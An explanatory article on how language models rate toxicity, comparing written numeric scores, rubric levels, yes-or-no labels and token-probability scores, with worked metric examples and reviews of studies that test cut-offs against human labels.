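# Language models as raters of toxicity: numerical scores, defined rubric levels and binary labels

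## How a language model rates toxicity and how its ratings are checked

Toxicity rating means judging how rude, hostile or hurtful a piece of text is. News sites and forums do it to decide which comments to hide, social scientists to measure how people treat each other online, and AI developers to clean training data and test what their own systems write. For most of the past decade, the usual tool was a classifier, a program that learns from many comments that people have labeled toxic or non-toxic. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can rate toxicity without that special training. A user pastes in a comment and asks for its toxicity on a scale of 1 to 10, and the model replies with a number such as 7.

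A language model that rates toxicity is called a model rater, and the number it gives a comment, such as 7, is a toxicity score. A moderator still has to decide whether to remove a comment that scores 7, and anyone who relies on the score needs a way to check it against human judgement. Both the decision and the check depend on what people mean by "toxic".

### What counts as toxic

The most used definition of toxicity comes from Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary that since 2017 has run Perspective API, a free online service that scores comments. In Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online*, Jigsaw defines toxicity as a "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable comment" that would probably drive someone out of the discussion. In *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, a review of 241 papers that use or study the service, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) found that the published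 definition requires a comment to be both rude and likely to drive someone away, while the people who labelled the training comments were told that either was enough. They also doubt that toxic comments drive people away, citing an experiment in which people spent less time on their social media feeds once researchers had removed the toxic posts.

Other papers define toxicity differently. *ToxiFrench* (Delaval, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a dataset of French forum comments, defines content as toxic if it can cause distress and make people feel unwelcome, uncomfortable or unsafe. *Something Just Like TRuST* (Atil, Sureddy and Passonneau, 2025) counts hate speech, abusive language and sexual harassment as toxic.

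The same comment can get different labels under different definitions of toxicity, as two invented examples show. "That was a damn good goal" is not toxic under Jigsaw's definition, because it would drive nobody away. But Atil and colleagues point out that some datasets treat every text with a swear word as toxic, which would include this one. "Did you even read the article, genius?" contains no swear word, but it is rude and could well make its target leave, so it meets Jigsaw's definition. It would count as harmless in a hate speech dataset, because hate speech usually means attacking people for a protected characteristic such as race or religion. A model rater that always gave each comment the same label could therefore be right on one dataset and wrong on another.

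### Where human labels come from

A model's rating of a text is checked against a human label, which usually combines the votes of several people. One widely used collection of labelled texts is Civil Comments, which began as a commenting plugin for news sites. According to Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for "civil_comments"*, the archive holds public comments written between 2015 and 2017 on about 50 English-language sites, and Jigsaw later added the toxicity labels.

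*Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) describes how comments were labelled for the dataset that Jigsaw released. Paid online crowd workers rated each comment as very toxic, toxic, hard to say, or not toxic. They saw each comment without the one it replied to, according to the dataset's page on the website of TensorFlow, a Google software library that also distributes the data.

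The public files record the share of raters who chose toxic or very toxic, and researchers turn that share into a label. In *"You" Is Not Toxic*, Yue and Vance (2026) label a comment toxic when the share is at least half. Two thirds of the 1.25 million comments they studied have exactly four raters, so two toxic votes are enough to label one of these comments toxic. A vote for "hard to say" has the same effect as a vote against. In the wording they reproduce, the toxic option describes a comment that is both rude and somewhat likely to make the rater leave. According to Hartmann and colleagues, the instructions kept these two conditions separate, and the votes do not show which reading a rater followed.

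Datasets differ in how they turn human ratings into labels. *Watch Your Language* (Kumar, AbuHashem and Durumeric, 2023) used comments from Reddit, Twitter and 4chan, each rated by five people on a five-point scale. It labelled a comment toxic if the median rating was "moderately toxic" or higher. Setting the threshold one level higher could have produced different labels from the same ratings.

People also often disagree before their votes are combined. In *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021), participants disagreed in some way about 85% of comments. Training only partly reduces this disagreement. After three rounds of training, six students in a study by Atil and colleagues reached a Krippendorff's alpha of only 0.56, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

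### The forms a judgement can take

A language model can rate toxicity in several forms, and Yue and Vance tried most of them on the same comments. The simplest is a yes-or-no answer, where the prompt defines toxicity and gives two options, so the model's answer is already a label.

A second type of rating is a named level. Yue and Vance gave their models the same four lettered options that the crowd raters had, and treated the top two as toxic. A scale with a written description for every level is called a rubric. The judge prompt in *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) uses a rubric from 1, "not toxic", to 5, "severely toxic". For any score of 3 or more, the model must also copy out the seven consecutive words that best justify the score. Delaval and colleagues also gave an example for each level of their 0-to-10 scale.

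When people ask whether a score can serve as a label, they mean a number the model writes out. Kumar and colleagues gave the model Jigsaw's definition of toxicity and asked for a rating from 1 to 10 with an explanation. Yue and Vance used a scale from 0 to 100. In both cases the model generates the number as the next piece of text, just as it generates any other word.

A researcher can also calculate a toxicity score from the probabilities a language model assigns to the possible answers, instead of using its written answer. Before a model writes a token (a word or part of a word), it computes a probability for every token that could come next. For five models with public weights, Yue and Vance took the probabilities of the four answer letters, rescaled them to add up to 1, and summed the two toxic ones. If a model gives 0.10 to "very toxic", 0.35 to "toxic", 0.15 to "hard to say" and 0.40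 to "not toxic", its token-probability score is 0.45. Its most likely written answer is "not toxic", which doesn't show how close the call was.

The last form is reasoning followed by a verdict. Delaval and colleagues have a model paraphrase the comment, judge its tone and intent, name any kind of veiled insult, give a score, and then decide yes or no. Because each token a model writes depends on the text before it, reasoning that comes first can change the verdict. Kumar and colleagues asked for the explanation after the rating, so it could not affect the rating.

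### From a number to a label

To turn a score into a label, someone picks a cut-off and labels every text that scores at or above it toxic. With a cut-off of 6, a text that scores 7 counts as toxic and one that scores 5 does not.

Perspective returns a toxicity score between 0 and 1. Its documentation, as a user quotes it on GitHub, explains the score as a probability, so 0.8 means that 8 out of 10 people would find the comment toxic. Hartmann and colleagues dispute that reading because Jigsaw normalised the scores on a collection that was half toxic, unlike real comment sections. Researchers have also used different cut-offs. Atil and colleagues chose 0.20 after trying several values on a small labelled sample, Kumar and colleagues reported results at 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, and an earlier study of eight platforms used 0.6.

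A researcher can fix the flag rate, the share of texts that the rater labels toxic, instead of a cut-off score. The crowd raters called 7.6% of the comments in Yue and Vance's study toxic. Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model from Anthropic, flagged 22.3% when it chose among the four named levels. Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from China, flagged 57% at the seemingly natural cut-off of 0.5 on its token-probability score. To compare raters on equal terms, Yue and Vance also ranked the comments by score and flagged only as many as the crowd had.

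### How researchers measure agreement

The standard measures are easiest to follow with a small invented example. Human raters have scored ten comments from 1 to 5, with 3 or more counting as toxic, and a model has scored the same comments from 1 to 10, with a cut-off of 6.

| Comment | Human rating | Human label | Model score | Model label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | toxic | 9 | toxic |
| B | 4 | toxic | 8 | toxic |
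| C | 4 | toxic | 6 | toxic |
| D | 3 | toxic | 4 | not toxic |
| E | 2 | not toxic | 7 | toxic |
| F | 1 | not toxic | 6 | toxic |
| G | 2 | not toxic | 4 | not toxic |
| H | 2 | not toxic | 3 | not toxic |
| I | 1 | not toxic | 2 | not toxic |
| J | 1 | not toxic | 1 | not toxic |

The model flags five comments, and three of them are toxic according to the human labels. Precision is the share of flagged comments that are toxic, which is 3/5 = 0.60. Recall is the share of toxic comments that the model flags. The model flags A, B and C but misses D, so recall is 3/4 = 0.75. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × 0.60 × 0.75 / (0.60 + 0.75) = 0.67, and it stays low if either one is low.

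The model and the humans give the same label to seven of the ten comments, an accuracy of 0.70, but some of those matches would happen by chance. The model labels half of the comments toxic, and the humans label four in ten toxic. Two raters who assigned labels at random at those rates would agree on "toxic" 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 of the time and on "not toxic" 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 of the time, or 0.50 in total. Cohen's kappa divides the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance, which gives (0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.40. Kappa is 1 when agreement is perfect and 0 when it is no better than chance.

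The same scores give different results at other cut-offs.

| Cut-off | Comments flagged | Precision | Recall | F1 | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7 | 0.57 | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.44 |
| 6 | 5 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| 8 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.55 |

Of these, 4 has the highest F1 and 8 has the highest kappa. Which is better depends on whether missing an insult or wrongly hiding a comment does more harm.

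Pearson's correlation, one of two further measures that need no cut-off, shows how closely the model's scores rise in step with the human ratings. For each comment, the calculation multiplies the difference between the human rating and its average (2.5) by the difference between the model's score and its average (5). The products add up to 25. Dividing this by the square root of the two sums of squared differences multiplied together, √(18.5 × 62) = 33.9, gives a correlation of 0.74, where 1 would be a perfect straight line. If the model scored every comment one point higher, the correlation would still be 0.74, but the number of comments flagged at a cut-off of 5 would rise from five to seven.

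The area under the ROC curve measures only how well the scores rank toxic comments above non-toxic ones. The curve plots recall against the share of non-toxic comments wrongly flagged, at every cut-off on the scale. Borkan and colleagues describe the area as the probability that a randomly chosen toxic comment scores higher than a randomly chosen non-toxic one. An area of 0.5 means the ranking is no better than chance. An area of 1.0 means some cut-off separates the two groups perfectly, but the area doesn't show which cut-off that is.

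Precision and accuracy also depend on the base rate, the share of texts in a collection that are toxic by the human labels. It is 40% in the invented set and 8% in Borkan and colleagues' data. Kumar and colleagues saw the effect in a related task, in which GPT-3.5, a model OpenAI released in 2022, predicted which comments Reddit moderators would remove. Its precision was 83% on a test set with equal numbers of removed and kept comments. Precision fell to 6.2% on live comments, of which moderators removed about 2%, in part because moderators miss many comments they would have removed. Accuracy rose from 70% to 90%, but a program that never flagged anything would have scored about 98% on the live comments.

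### Consistency and correctness

A model rater is consistent if the same text gets the same score across runs, prompts or models. Developers can make answers to a repeated question more consistent, though not more accurate, by lowering the model's temperature, which controls how much chance enters its choice of words. Kumar and colleagues set the temperature to zero for this reason.

Yue and Vance measured both the consistency of Claude Haiku 5.5's toxicity labels and their agreement with crowd labels. When the model labeled about 60,000 comments a second time, only 2.4% of its flags changed, and kappa between the two runs was 0.93. Kappa between the model and the crowd's labels was only 0.25, while a single crowd rater reached 0.43 against the majority of the others. Haiku made largely the same mistakes each time, including a tendency to label comments containing "you" as toxic, and repeating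 the labeling does not expose such consistent errors.

### The end of Perspective API

Until now most researchers could rely on Jigsaw's Perspective service to rate toxicity. At its peak it handled 500 million requests a day. Among the papers that Hartmann and colleagues reviewed, 50 used it to study online discussion, 29 to filter training text for language models, and 61 to evaluate language models. But Jigsaw retrained Perspective without notice. When other researchers rescored RealToxicityPrompts, a standard test set, about 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed the other way.

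Jigsaw is closing its Perspective API. Its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* says that the company accepted usage requests until February 2026, will keep the service running until December 31, 2026, and offers no direct help with moving to a replacement. Language models are the obvious replacement. When a user asked on the support forum of Discourse, which makes forum software, whether to switch to them, the answer was a clear yes.

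Kumar and colleagues treat a language model's toxicity score much like a classifier's score, using a suitable cut-off to turn it into a label. Delaval and colleagues consider such scores unreliable for that purpose. They say that a rubric with an example at each level makes their own scores more dependable, but they still use the score only as an auxiliary signal alongside the model's reasoning when deciding the verdict.

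## The case for using the score as the label

People who use toxicity scores as labels need toxic comments to score higher than harmless ones, even if a 7 doesn't mean the same thing everywhere. They also need a cut-off at which the labels match human labels at least as well as existing tools do. The best-known evidence that language models meet both needs comes from Kumar and colleagues, who compared them with Perspective in 2023.

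### Written scores against Perspective

For this comparison, Kumar and colleagues drew 5,000 toxic and 5,000 non-toxic comments from a collection of 107,000. They prompted OpenAI's GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Pro to score each comment from 1 to 10, and ran the same comments through Perspective. All four models are long out of date, so the figures show what the method could do in 2023.

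The language models ranked the comments slightly better than Perspective did. The area under the ROC curve was 0.76 for Perspective and between 0.77 and 0.81 for GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Gemini Pro.

The gap looks wider once a cut-off turns the scores into labels. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both reached an accuracy of 0.73 and an F1 of 0.75 at their best cut-offs, while Perspective reached 0.66 and 0.64 at its best cut-off, 0.5. But the F1 figures overstate the language models' lead, because Kumar and colleagues tried nine cut-offs for each language model and none below 0.5 for Perspective. A cut-off of zero would have raised Perspective's F1 to 0.67, since flagging every comment when half are toxic gives a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1. The ROC area covers every cut-off for all three systems, so the language models' smaller lead there is the fairer measure.

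Part of their results shows how the labels change as the cut-off moves from 3 to 9.

| Model and measure | Cut-off 3 | Cut-off 5 | Cut-off 6 | Cut-off 7 | Cut-off 8 | Cut-off 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, precision | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| GPT-3.5, recall | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.58 | 0.34 |
| GPT-3.5, F1 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.49 |
| GPT-4, precision | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.93 |
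| GPT-4, recall | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.52 | 0.27 |
| GPT-4, F1 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.42 |
| Gemini Pro, precision | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| Gemini Pro, recall | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.70 |
| Gemini Pro, F1 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.70 |

Precision rises and recall falls with each increase in the cut-off, as they should if higher scores mark comments that people are more likely to call toxic. F1 barely changes in the middle of the scale. For GPT-3.5 it stays between 0.73 and 0.75 at cut-offs from 3 to 7, so choosing a slightly wrong cut-off in that range has little effect on F1. The paper's summary of results lists a cut-off of 7 for GPT-3.5 but gives the precision and recall that the full table reports for 6, though F1 differs by only 0.01 between the two.

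A cut-off that suits one model can be badly wrong for another. Judging by the precision and recall in the table, GPT-4 flagged about 55% of the comments at a cut-off of 5, and Gemini Pro flagged about 80%. Gemini Pro's cut-off had to be 9 to produce roughly the same labels as GPT-4 at 5 or 6.

Some of the remaining errors may be mistakes in the human labels. When two reviewers went through 100 comments that GPT-4 had flagged and the human raters had not, they agreed with GPT-4 on 28. If that sample is typical, GPT-4's precision at a cut-off of 5 would be about 0.79 instead of 0.71. GPT-4's most common real error, in 34 of the 100 comments, was to flag swear words, slurs or stereotypes that were used without harmful intent. Among 100 toxic comments that GPT-4 missed, the most common error, in 45, was failing to recognise an attack.

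Kumar and colleagues also tested whether a higher score means a more toxic comment. Pearson's correlation between the score and the median human rating was 0.60 for GPT-3.5, 0.61 for GPT-4 and 0.50 for Gemini Pro. They call the first two correlations strong and suggest that moderators could match their response to the severity of a comment. A correlation of 0.61 means that the scores account for about 37% of the variation in the human ratings. That is enough to sort comments roughly by severity, but many would be out of place.

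### Giving the model a definition

These results depended on the definition of toxicity in the prompt. When Kumar and colleagues left the definition out in a test of GPT-3.5 on 1,000 comments, recall fell from 0.84 to 0.13 and F1 from 0.75 to 0.22, while precision rose from 0.69 to 0.85. A cut-off that is too high also produces few flags, most of them correct, so GPT-3.5 may have given lower scores when it had no definition. The paper reports only one result for each prompt, so it is unclear whether a lower cut-off would have restored the recall, but in either case a cut-off chosen with one prompt can fail with another.

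Koh, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Recognize Toxicity?*, made the definition a replaceable part of the prompt. Their method, LATTE, begins with a search for the best wording. They compared two formats, a plain instruction and a code-like template, and three scales: 0 to 1, 1 to 10 and 1 to 100. They also tried adding a definition, an instruction to think step by step, antonyms of "toxic", and translations of "toxicity" into Korean and Sanskrit. They used 50 texts from each of two datasets for the search and 500 from each for the final test.

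The definition made a large difference, while the opposites and the translations tended to make the results worse. The effect of the scale depended on the format and the model. With the code-like template, GPT-4 caught more toxic texts as the scale grew from 0–1 to 1–10 and then to 1–100. With the plain instruction, it caught fewer as the scale grew, and Llama 2, an open model from Meta, showed the opposite trend. The best prompt combined a plain instruction, the 0-to-1 scale, a definition and an instruction to think step by step, although Kumar and colleagues had found that a similar step-by-step instruction made no difference. The sample had 50 texts, so a single text changes accuracy by two percentage points, and the search is weak evidence of which scale is best in general.

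The winning scale also limits what LATTE can show about cut-offs. The prompt restricts the model to whole numbers from 0 to 1, which leaves only 0 and 1, so every cut-off above 0 gives the same labels. Koh and colleagues include a threshold in their formula but state no value for it. They describe the 0-to-1 scale as a binary setting, explaining that the models of the time had limited mathematical ability and that no benchmark measured toxicity on a continuous scale. In practice, LATTE gives the model a definition and a yes-or-no question to answer with a digit.

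LATTE with GPT-4 did well as a labelling method, reaching an average F1 of 0.797, against 0.678 for the ToxiGen classifier, the best of the older tools. The two datasets contribute very differently to that average. ParaDetox pairs rude comments with polite rewordings and treats swearing as toxic. Prosocial Dialogue contains conversational remarks, and its prompt defines toxicity as breaking a guideline such as "It's wrong to take part in violence." In the table below, the F1 for each dataset is calculated from the shares of toxic and safe texts that each rater labelled correctly.

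| Rater | F1 on ParaDetox | F1 on Prosocial Dialogue | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 0.96 | 0.34 | 0.65 |
| ToxiGen | 0.89 | 0.47 | 0.68 |
| LATTE with Llama 2 70B | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| LATTE with GPT-4 | 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.80 |

Perspective beat both versions of LATTE on ParaDetox, where toxicity means roughly what Perspective was trained to detect. LATTE's lead comes entirely from Prosocial Dialogue, which counts as toxic a remark about turning to harder drugs after trouble in a Spanish class. Such a remark is unlikely to drive people out of a discussion. A language model can be given a new definition of toxicity, while Perspective can't. For anyone whose rules differ from Jigsaw's, that flexibility may matter more than a few points of accuracy on ordinary insults.

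The wording of the definition still matters. When Koh and colleagues paraphrased it with less common terms, the share of toxic remarks in Prosocial Dialogue that GPT-4 detected fell by 7.6 percentage points. Changes to spacing, capitals and punctuation moved that share by less than three points. Newer models did not always do better with the same method. Average accuracy was 82.2% with GPT-4, 79.3% with GPT-4 Turbo, 82.4% with GPT-4o and 88.7% with Llama 3 70B.

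Koh and colleagues argue that a model should pass a check for its own biases before anyone uses it as a rater. They gave each model a 29-item psychological questionnaire on aggression, on which men average about 78 points. GPT-4 scored 77 and GPT-3.5 scored 108, and GPT-3.5 later reached only 61% accuracy on ParaDetox, against 91% for GPT-4. But two models are too few to show that the questionnaire predicts anything, and GPT-3.5 was also the weaker model overall. Their warning about political bias has firmer support. GPT-4 was right only 18% of the time on one-sided answers to contentious political questions, which the dataset counts as unacceptable, while guessing would be right 50% of the time.

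### Yes-or-no answers against written probabilities

LATTE's final prompt allows only two scores, so it can't show whether a graded score adds anything to a yes or no. *"HOT" ChatGPT* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2023) tested this by asking GPT-3.5 for both a yes or no and a graded score on the same 3,481 comments on political news from Reddit, Twitter and YouTube. Five crowd workers had judged whether each comment was hateful, offensive or toxic, and the majority decided the label. About 23% of the comments were labelled toxic.

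When the prompt asked for yes or no, GPT-3.5 caught 86% of the toxic comments, but only 47% of its flags were correct, for an F1 of 0.61. Those figures imply that it called about 42% of all comments toxic, nearly twice as many as the crowd workers did.

In another prompt, Li and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 for the probability, from 0 to 1, that a comment was toxic. Although called a probability, the number is a toxicity score that the model writes out. They then turned the scores into labels at cut-offs of 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. F1 rose with the cut-off for both toxic and non-toxic comments. At 0.9, the cut-off they chose, the labels agreed with the crowd clearly better than the yes-or-no answers had, mainly because GPT-3.5 wrongly flagged fewer harmless comments. The best cut-offs for the other two categories were lower, with F1 highest at 0.7 for hateful comments and at 0.7 or 0.8 for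 offensive ones.

A yes-or-no answer contains a cut-off, the point at which the model switches from no to yes. GPT-3.5's cut-off for the word "toxic" was much lower than the crowd's. Users can correct this mismatch afterwards if they have scores, but with only yes-or-no answers they have to rewrite the prompt and run it again.

This result calls for caution because Li and colleagues chose the 0.9 cut-off on the same comments they tested it on. It was also the highest value they tried, so the best cut-off could be higher. GPT-3.5 seldom gave a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and Li and colleagues doubt that a comment scored 0.6 is really more likely to be toxic than one scored 0.4. The scores also did not track the number of crowd workers who had objected to a comment. Repeated runs at temperature zero were slightly less consistent for probabilities than for yes-or-no answers, with a Krippendorff's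 alpha of 0.95 against 0.98, but both figures are high.

### Results with newer models

Later studies support parts of the case. *How Growing Toxicity Manifests* (2025), a study of posts about immigration on X, used language models instead of Perspective because Perspective estimates how likely a post is to be toxic, not how severe the toxicity is. On a scale from 1 to 5, an OpenAI model's scores had a correlation of 0.77 with human ratings, and scores from Gemma, a small open model from Google, had a correlation of 0.72. Both are higher than the 0.61 that GPT-4 reached in 2023, but the texts and raters differ, so the improvement may not be due entirely to the newer models. Rating the posts with Gemma cost about $20. The study used the scores to measure severity, so it supports using them to rank posts but doesn't test a cut-off.

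Yue and Vance do test a cut-off. Claude Haiku 5.5 flagged far more news comments than the crowd did when it chose among four named levels. It also rated a 5% sample of the comments from 0 to 100. When Yue and Vance flagged only the highest-rated comments, matching the number the crowd had called toxic, kappa was 0.31, compared with 0.25 for the named levels. The two prompts define toxicity differently, so the cut-off may not explain the whole gain, but the direction matches what Li and colleagues found with a much older model.

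A well-chosen cut-off improved a current model's labels, but they still agreed poorly with the crowd's, with a kappa of 0.31. Because the model flagged exactly as many comments as the crowd, its precision and recall were equal, at about 0.36. Roughly two in three of its flags were therefore wrong by the crowd's labels. Only 7.5% of the comments in the collection were toxic, and when toxic comments are that rare, false alarms greatly reduce precision.

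### Scores from token probabilities

A written score from 1 to 10 has at most ten values, and models may not use all of them. In the full results of Kumar and colleagues, GPT-3.5 has the same precision and recall at cut-offs of 9 and 10, which suggests that it almost never gave a 9. It gave its top score to about 19% of the comments. A moderator with time to review only the worst 5% could not have used the scores to find them, because all the comments in that 19% had the same score.

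A token-probability score avoids the problem because it can take almost any value between 0 and 1. Deng, Zollo and colleagues (2025), in *QuEst*, used one to compare eight chatbots by the toxicity of their worst replies. They asked a larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, to judge each reply in a single word, for example "safe" or "unsafe", and read the probabilities of the two words before the model produced either. The score is

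toxicity = P(unsafe) / (P(unsafe) + P(safe)).

Suppose the model gives "unsafe" a probability of 0.18 and "safe" 0.72, with the remaining 0.10 spread over words that don't answer the question. The score is 0.18 / 0.90 = 0.20. The written answer would most likely be "safe", the same as for a reply with a score of 0.01. Deng and colleagues needed to tell such replies apart because they wanted the average toxicity of the worst quarter of each chatbot's replies. With plain labels, two chatbots with a third of their replies flagged would both have received the maximum.

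A fine-grained score matters most to users who can tolerate very few false alarms. *Toxicity Detection for Free* (Hu, Piet and colleagues, 2024) studied this with prompts sent to chatbots, where "toxic" means likely to lead to a harmful reply. One of their detectors was Llama Guard, a Meta model that always answers "safe" or "unsafe". They subtracted the raw value the model computes for "safe" from the one for "unsafe", which gave them a graded score and let them set a cut-off for any rate of false alarms.

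Their own detector, MULI, needs no separate rating model. It uses the values that the chatbot answering the prompt computes for every possible first word of its reply. Words that often open a refusal, such as "Sorry", get higher values after a toxic prompt, even when the chatbot then complies. A simple statistical model, trained on about 5,000 labelled prompts, combines these values into one score. The following numbers correspond to the published rates on a test set of 4,721 harmless and 362 toxic prompts.

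| False-alarm rate | Harmless prompts flagged | Toxic prompts caught by Llama Guard | Toxic prompts caught by MULI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 472 | 329 | 356 |
| 1% | 47 | 180 | 294 |
| 0.1% | 5 | 19 | 154 |

At a false-alarm rate of 10%, MULI and Llama Guard look similar, but at 0.1% MULI catches eight times as many toxic prompts. Part of its advantage comes from being trained on prompts from the same collection as the test set, which Llama Guard was not. Hu and colleagues report only one result for GPT-4o on this test set. GPT-4o caught 71.8% of the toxic prompts and wrongly flagged 1.4% of the harmless ones, while MULI caught 86.7% at the same false-alarm rate.

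In a smaller trial, Hu and colleagues tried to get a graded score without token probabilities by having Llama 2 answer each of 200 prompts 100 times and using the share of refusals as the score. This score caught half of the toxic prompts with a false-alarm limit of 10%, but none with a limit of 1%, apparently because Llama 2 had also refused some harmless prompts every time, which tied them with the toxic ones for the highest score. The value for a single opening word, "I", caught 31% at the 1% limit and took one pass through the model instead of 100 replies.

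Token probabilities also have drawbacks. Some commercial services don't expose them, and the values can crowd together at the ends of the scale. Deng and colleagues decided against using Llama Guard as a rater because its scores tend to be close to 0 or 1. A token probability also reflects how likely the model is to answer "toxic" rather than how bad the text is, so a mild but unmistakable insult can score as high as a threat. Users who prompt for a written number can ask about severity directly.

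Current evidence doesn't settle whether written ratings or token probabilities give better labels. Of the seven models that Yue and Vance compared at the crowd's flag rate, the two that agreed best with the crowd were Claude models with written ratings. The five open models, whose scores came from token probabilities, agreed less (Gemma, for example, had a kappa of 0.26). But the Claude models may be better raters whatever the type of score, and the comparison can't separate the two effects.

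### Choosing which mistakes to make

The main argument for scores is that users can choose a cut-off according to which mistakes they most want to avoid. Kumar and colleagues cite earlier researchers who used a high cut-off because they needed to be sure that each comment they labelled toxic was toxic, and others who used a lower one to balance precision and recall. They describe the score as a lever for moderators. Perspective's users already choose cut-offs this way. *Digital Guardians* (2025), a comparison of moderation tools on comments from German newspapers, reports that Perspective's documentation recommends a cut-off of 0.7 to 0.9 for research, adjusted to the application. It also reports that users can set a separate cut-off for each category, such as insults or threats.

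GPT-4's results on the 10,000 comments show how much the choice matters. The first two columns of figures below are calculated from its precision and recall. The last three give a weighted total of all mistakes under different assumptions about which kind is worse, with each mistake of the less serious kind counting as 1.

| Cut-off | Toxic comments missed | False alarms | Cost if both are equally bad | Cost if a miss is five times worse | Cost if a false alarm is five times worse |
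|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 600 | 2,500 | 3,100 | **5,500** | 13,100 |
| 5 | 1,100 | 1,600 | 2,700 | 7,100 | 9,100 |
| 7 | 1,600 | 1,000 | **2,600** | 9,000 | 6,600 |
| 9 | 3,650 | 100 | 3,750 | 18,350 | **4,150** |

A forum for children might decide that missing an insult is five times worse than wrongly hiding a comment, in which case it should choose 3 from these four cut-offs. A platform that suspends people automatically might decide the reverse and choose 9. Both could use the same scores, and either could change its cut-off later without running the model again. If GPT-4 had answered only yes or no, both would have had to accept the same mix of mistakes.

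Each platform needs a human-labelled sample of its own comments to fill in such a table. Half the comments used for the counts above were toxic. Where toxic comments are rarer, false alarms make up more of the mistakes, and the best cut-off tends to be higher.

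## The case against using the score as the label

Delaval and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, score every comment in their French dataset, but they did not use the score as the label. Their reason was that earlier work had found that continuous scores "can be unreliable for direct thresholding", which means using a cut-off to turn scores into labels. They cite only the LATTE paper by Koh and colleagues for this.

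### What the cited source shows

Testing the claim requires comparing labels from a graded score with a cut-off against labels from a yes-or-no question. Koh and colleagues did not make that comparison, because LATTE itself applies a cut-off to a score that can only be 0 or 1.

Their trial of longer scales comes closest, but its results went in opposite directions depending on the prompt format. The paper also gives no cut-off for those scales, so a badly chosen one could explain the cases in which GPT-4 caught fewer toxic texts.

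Koh and colleagues report one clear case of a continuous score failing as a label. They trained a classifier on hate speech and applied a cut-off of 0.5 to its scores. It caught only 4% of the toxic texts in ParaDetox, where swearing counts as toxic, although it passed 98% of the harmless ones. But this was a conventional classifier, not a language model writing a number. They attribute the failure to its training data and report no other cut-off.

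They do give the models' limited mathematical ability as one reason for keeping to a binary test, and they expected better models to overcome it. The citation therefore supports some caution about numbers written by the models of early 2024, but not the claim that researchers had tested cut-offs on such numbers and found them unreliable.

Delaval and colleagues also trust their scores more than the claim suggests. In a footnote they call the scores "consistently convincing", and their project used a cut-off, automatically labelling a comment non-toxic if it scored 3 or less. The case against using scores as labels therefore needs other evidence.

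### The same cut-off in different models

Cut-offs transfer poorly between models because models spread their scores differently. Kumar and colleagues published the precision and recall for each cut-off, which is enough to calculate, to within a percentage point or two, how often each model gave each score to their 10,000 comments.

| Score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
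| GPT-3.5 | 8% | 17% | 10% | 3% | 4% | 8% | 14% | 17% | 0% | 19% |
| GPT-4 | 18% | 13% | 8% | 6% | 6% | 5% | 13% | 16% | 1% | 13% |
| Gemini Pro | 12% | 4% | 2% | 2% | 4% | 2% | 6% | 18% | 24% | 25% |

Gemini Pro gave two thirds of the comments an 8 or higher, while GPT-4 did so for fewer than a third. At a cut-off of 5, GPT-4 wrongly flagged 32% of the harmless comments, GPT-3.5 flagged 40% and Gemini Pro flagged 65%. A moderator who switched from GPT-4 to Gemini Pro and kept the same cut-off would have doubled the false alarms.

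Updating a model can have a similar effect. In their test on 95 Reddit communities, Kumar and colleagues gave the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 the same prompts and comments. Median recall fell from 63% to 40%, while median precision rose from 75% to 83%. The newer version was less likely to flag comments for removal. GPT-3.5 answered yes or no in this test, so this kind of shift can happen without a score.

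Current models also differ from one another. Of the news comments that Yue and Vance studied, the larger Claude model, Sonnet 5.5, flagged 27%, and Haiku 5.5 flagged 22%.

### Scores that models seldom give

A ten-point scale may offer only a few useful cut-offs. GPT-3.5 almost never gave a 9, so cut-offs of 9 and 10 both flag 19% of comments, while a cut-off of 8 flags 36%. Gemini Pro gave 9s and 10s so often that raising the cut-off from 9 to 10 reduces the share of comments flagged from 49% to 25%.

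Some later models have used even fewer points. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) had models grade Thai law essays on a scale with half points. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave only two scores, 3.5 and 7.5, to the 15 answers that several graders had marked. Its written justifications were coherent legal analyses, so a sensible explanation doesn't guarantee that a model's scores reflect fine distinctions.

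In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), 12 models rated the quality of chatbot replies. Their scores clustered near the top of the scale and often tied. When a model rated the same reply ten times, at least one in five of its ratings differed from the most common score.

*TrustJudge* (2025) explains that a single written score discards information about how likely the model considered other scores. Suppose a model gives one comment a 60% chance of a 7 and a 40% chance of a 9, and gives another a 60% chance of a 7 and a 40% chance of a 3. The most likely written score is 7 for both, so a cut-off of 6 flags both. The probability-weighted averages are 7.8 and 5.4, so applying the same cut-off to them flags only the first comment.

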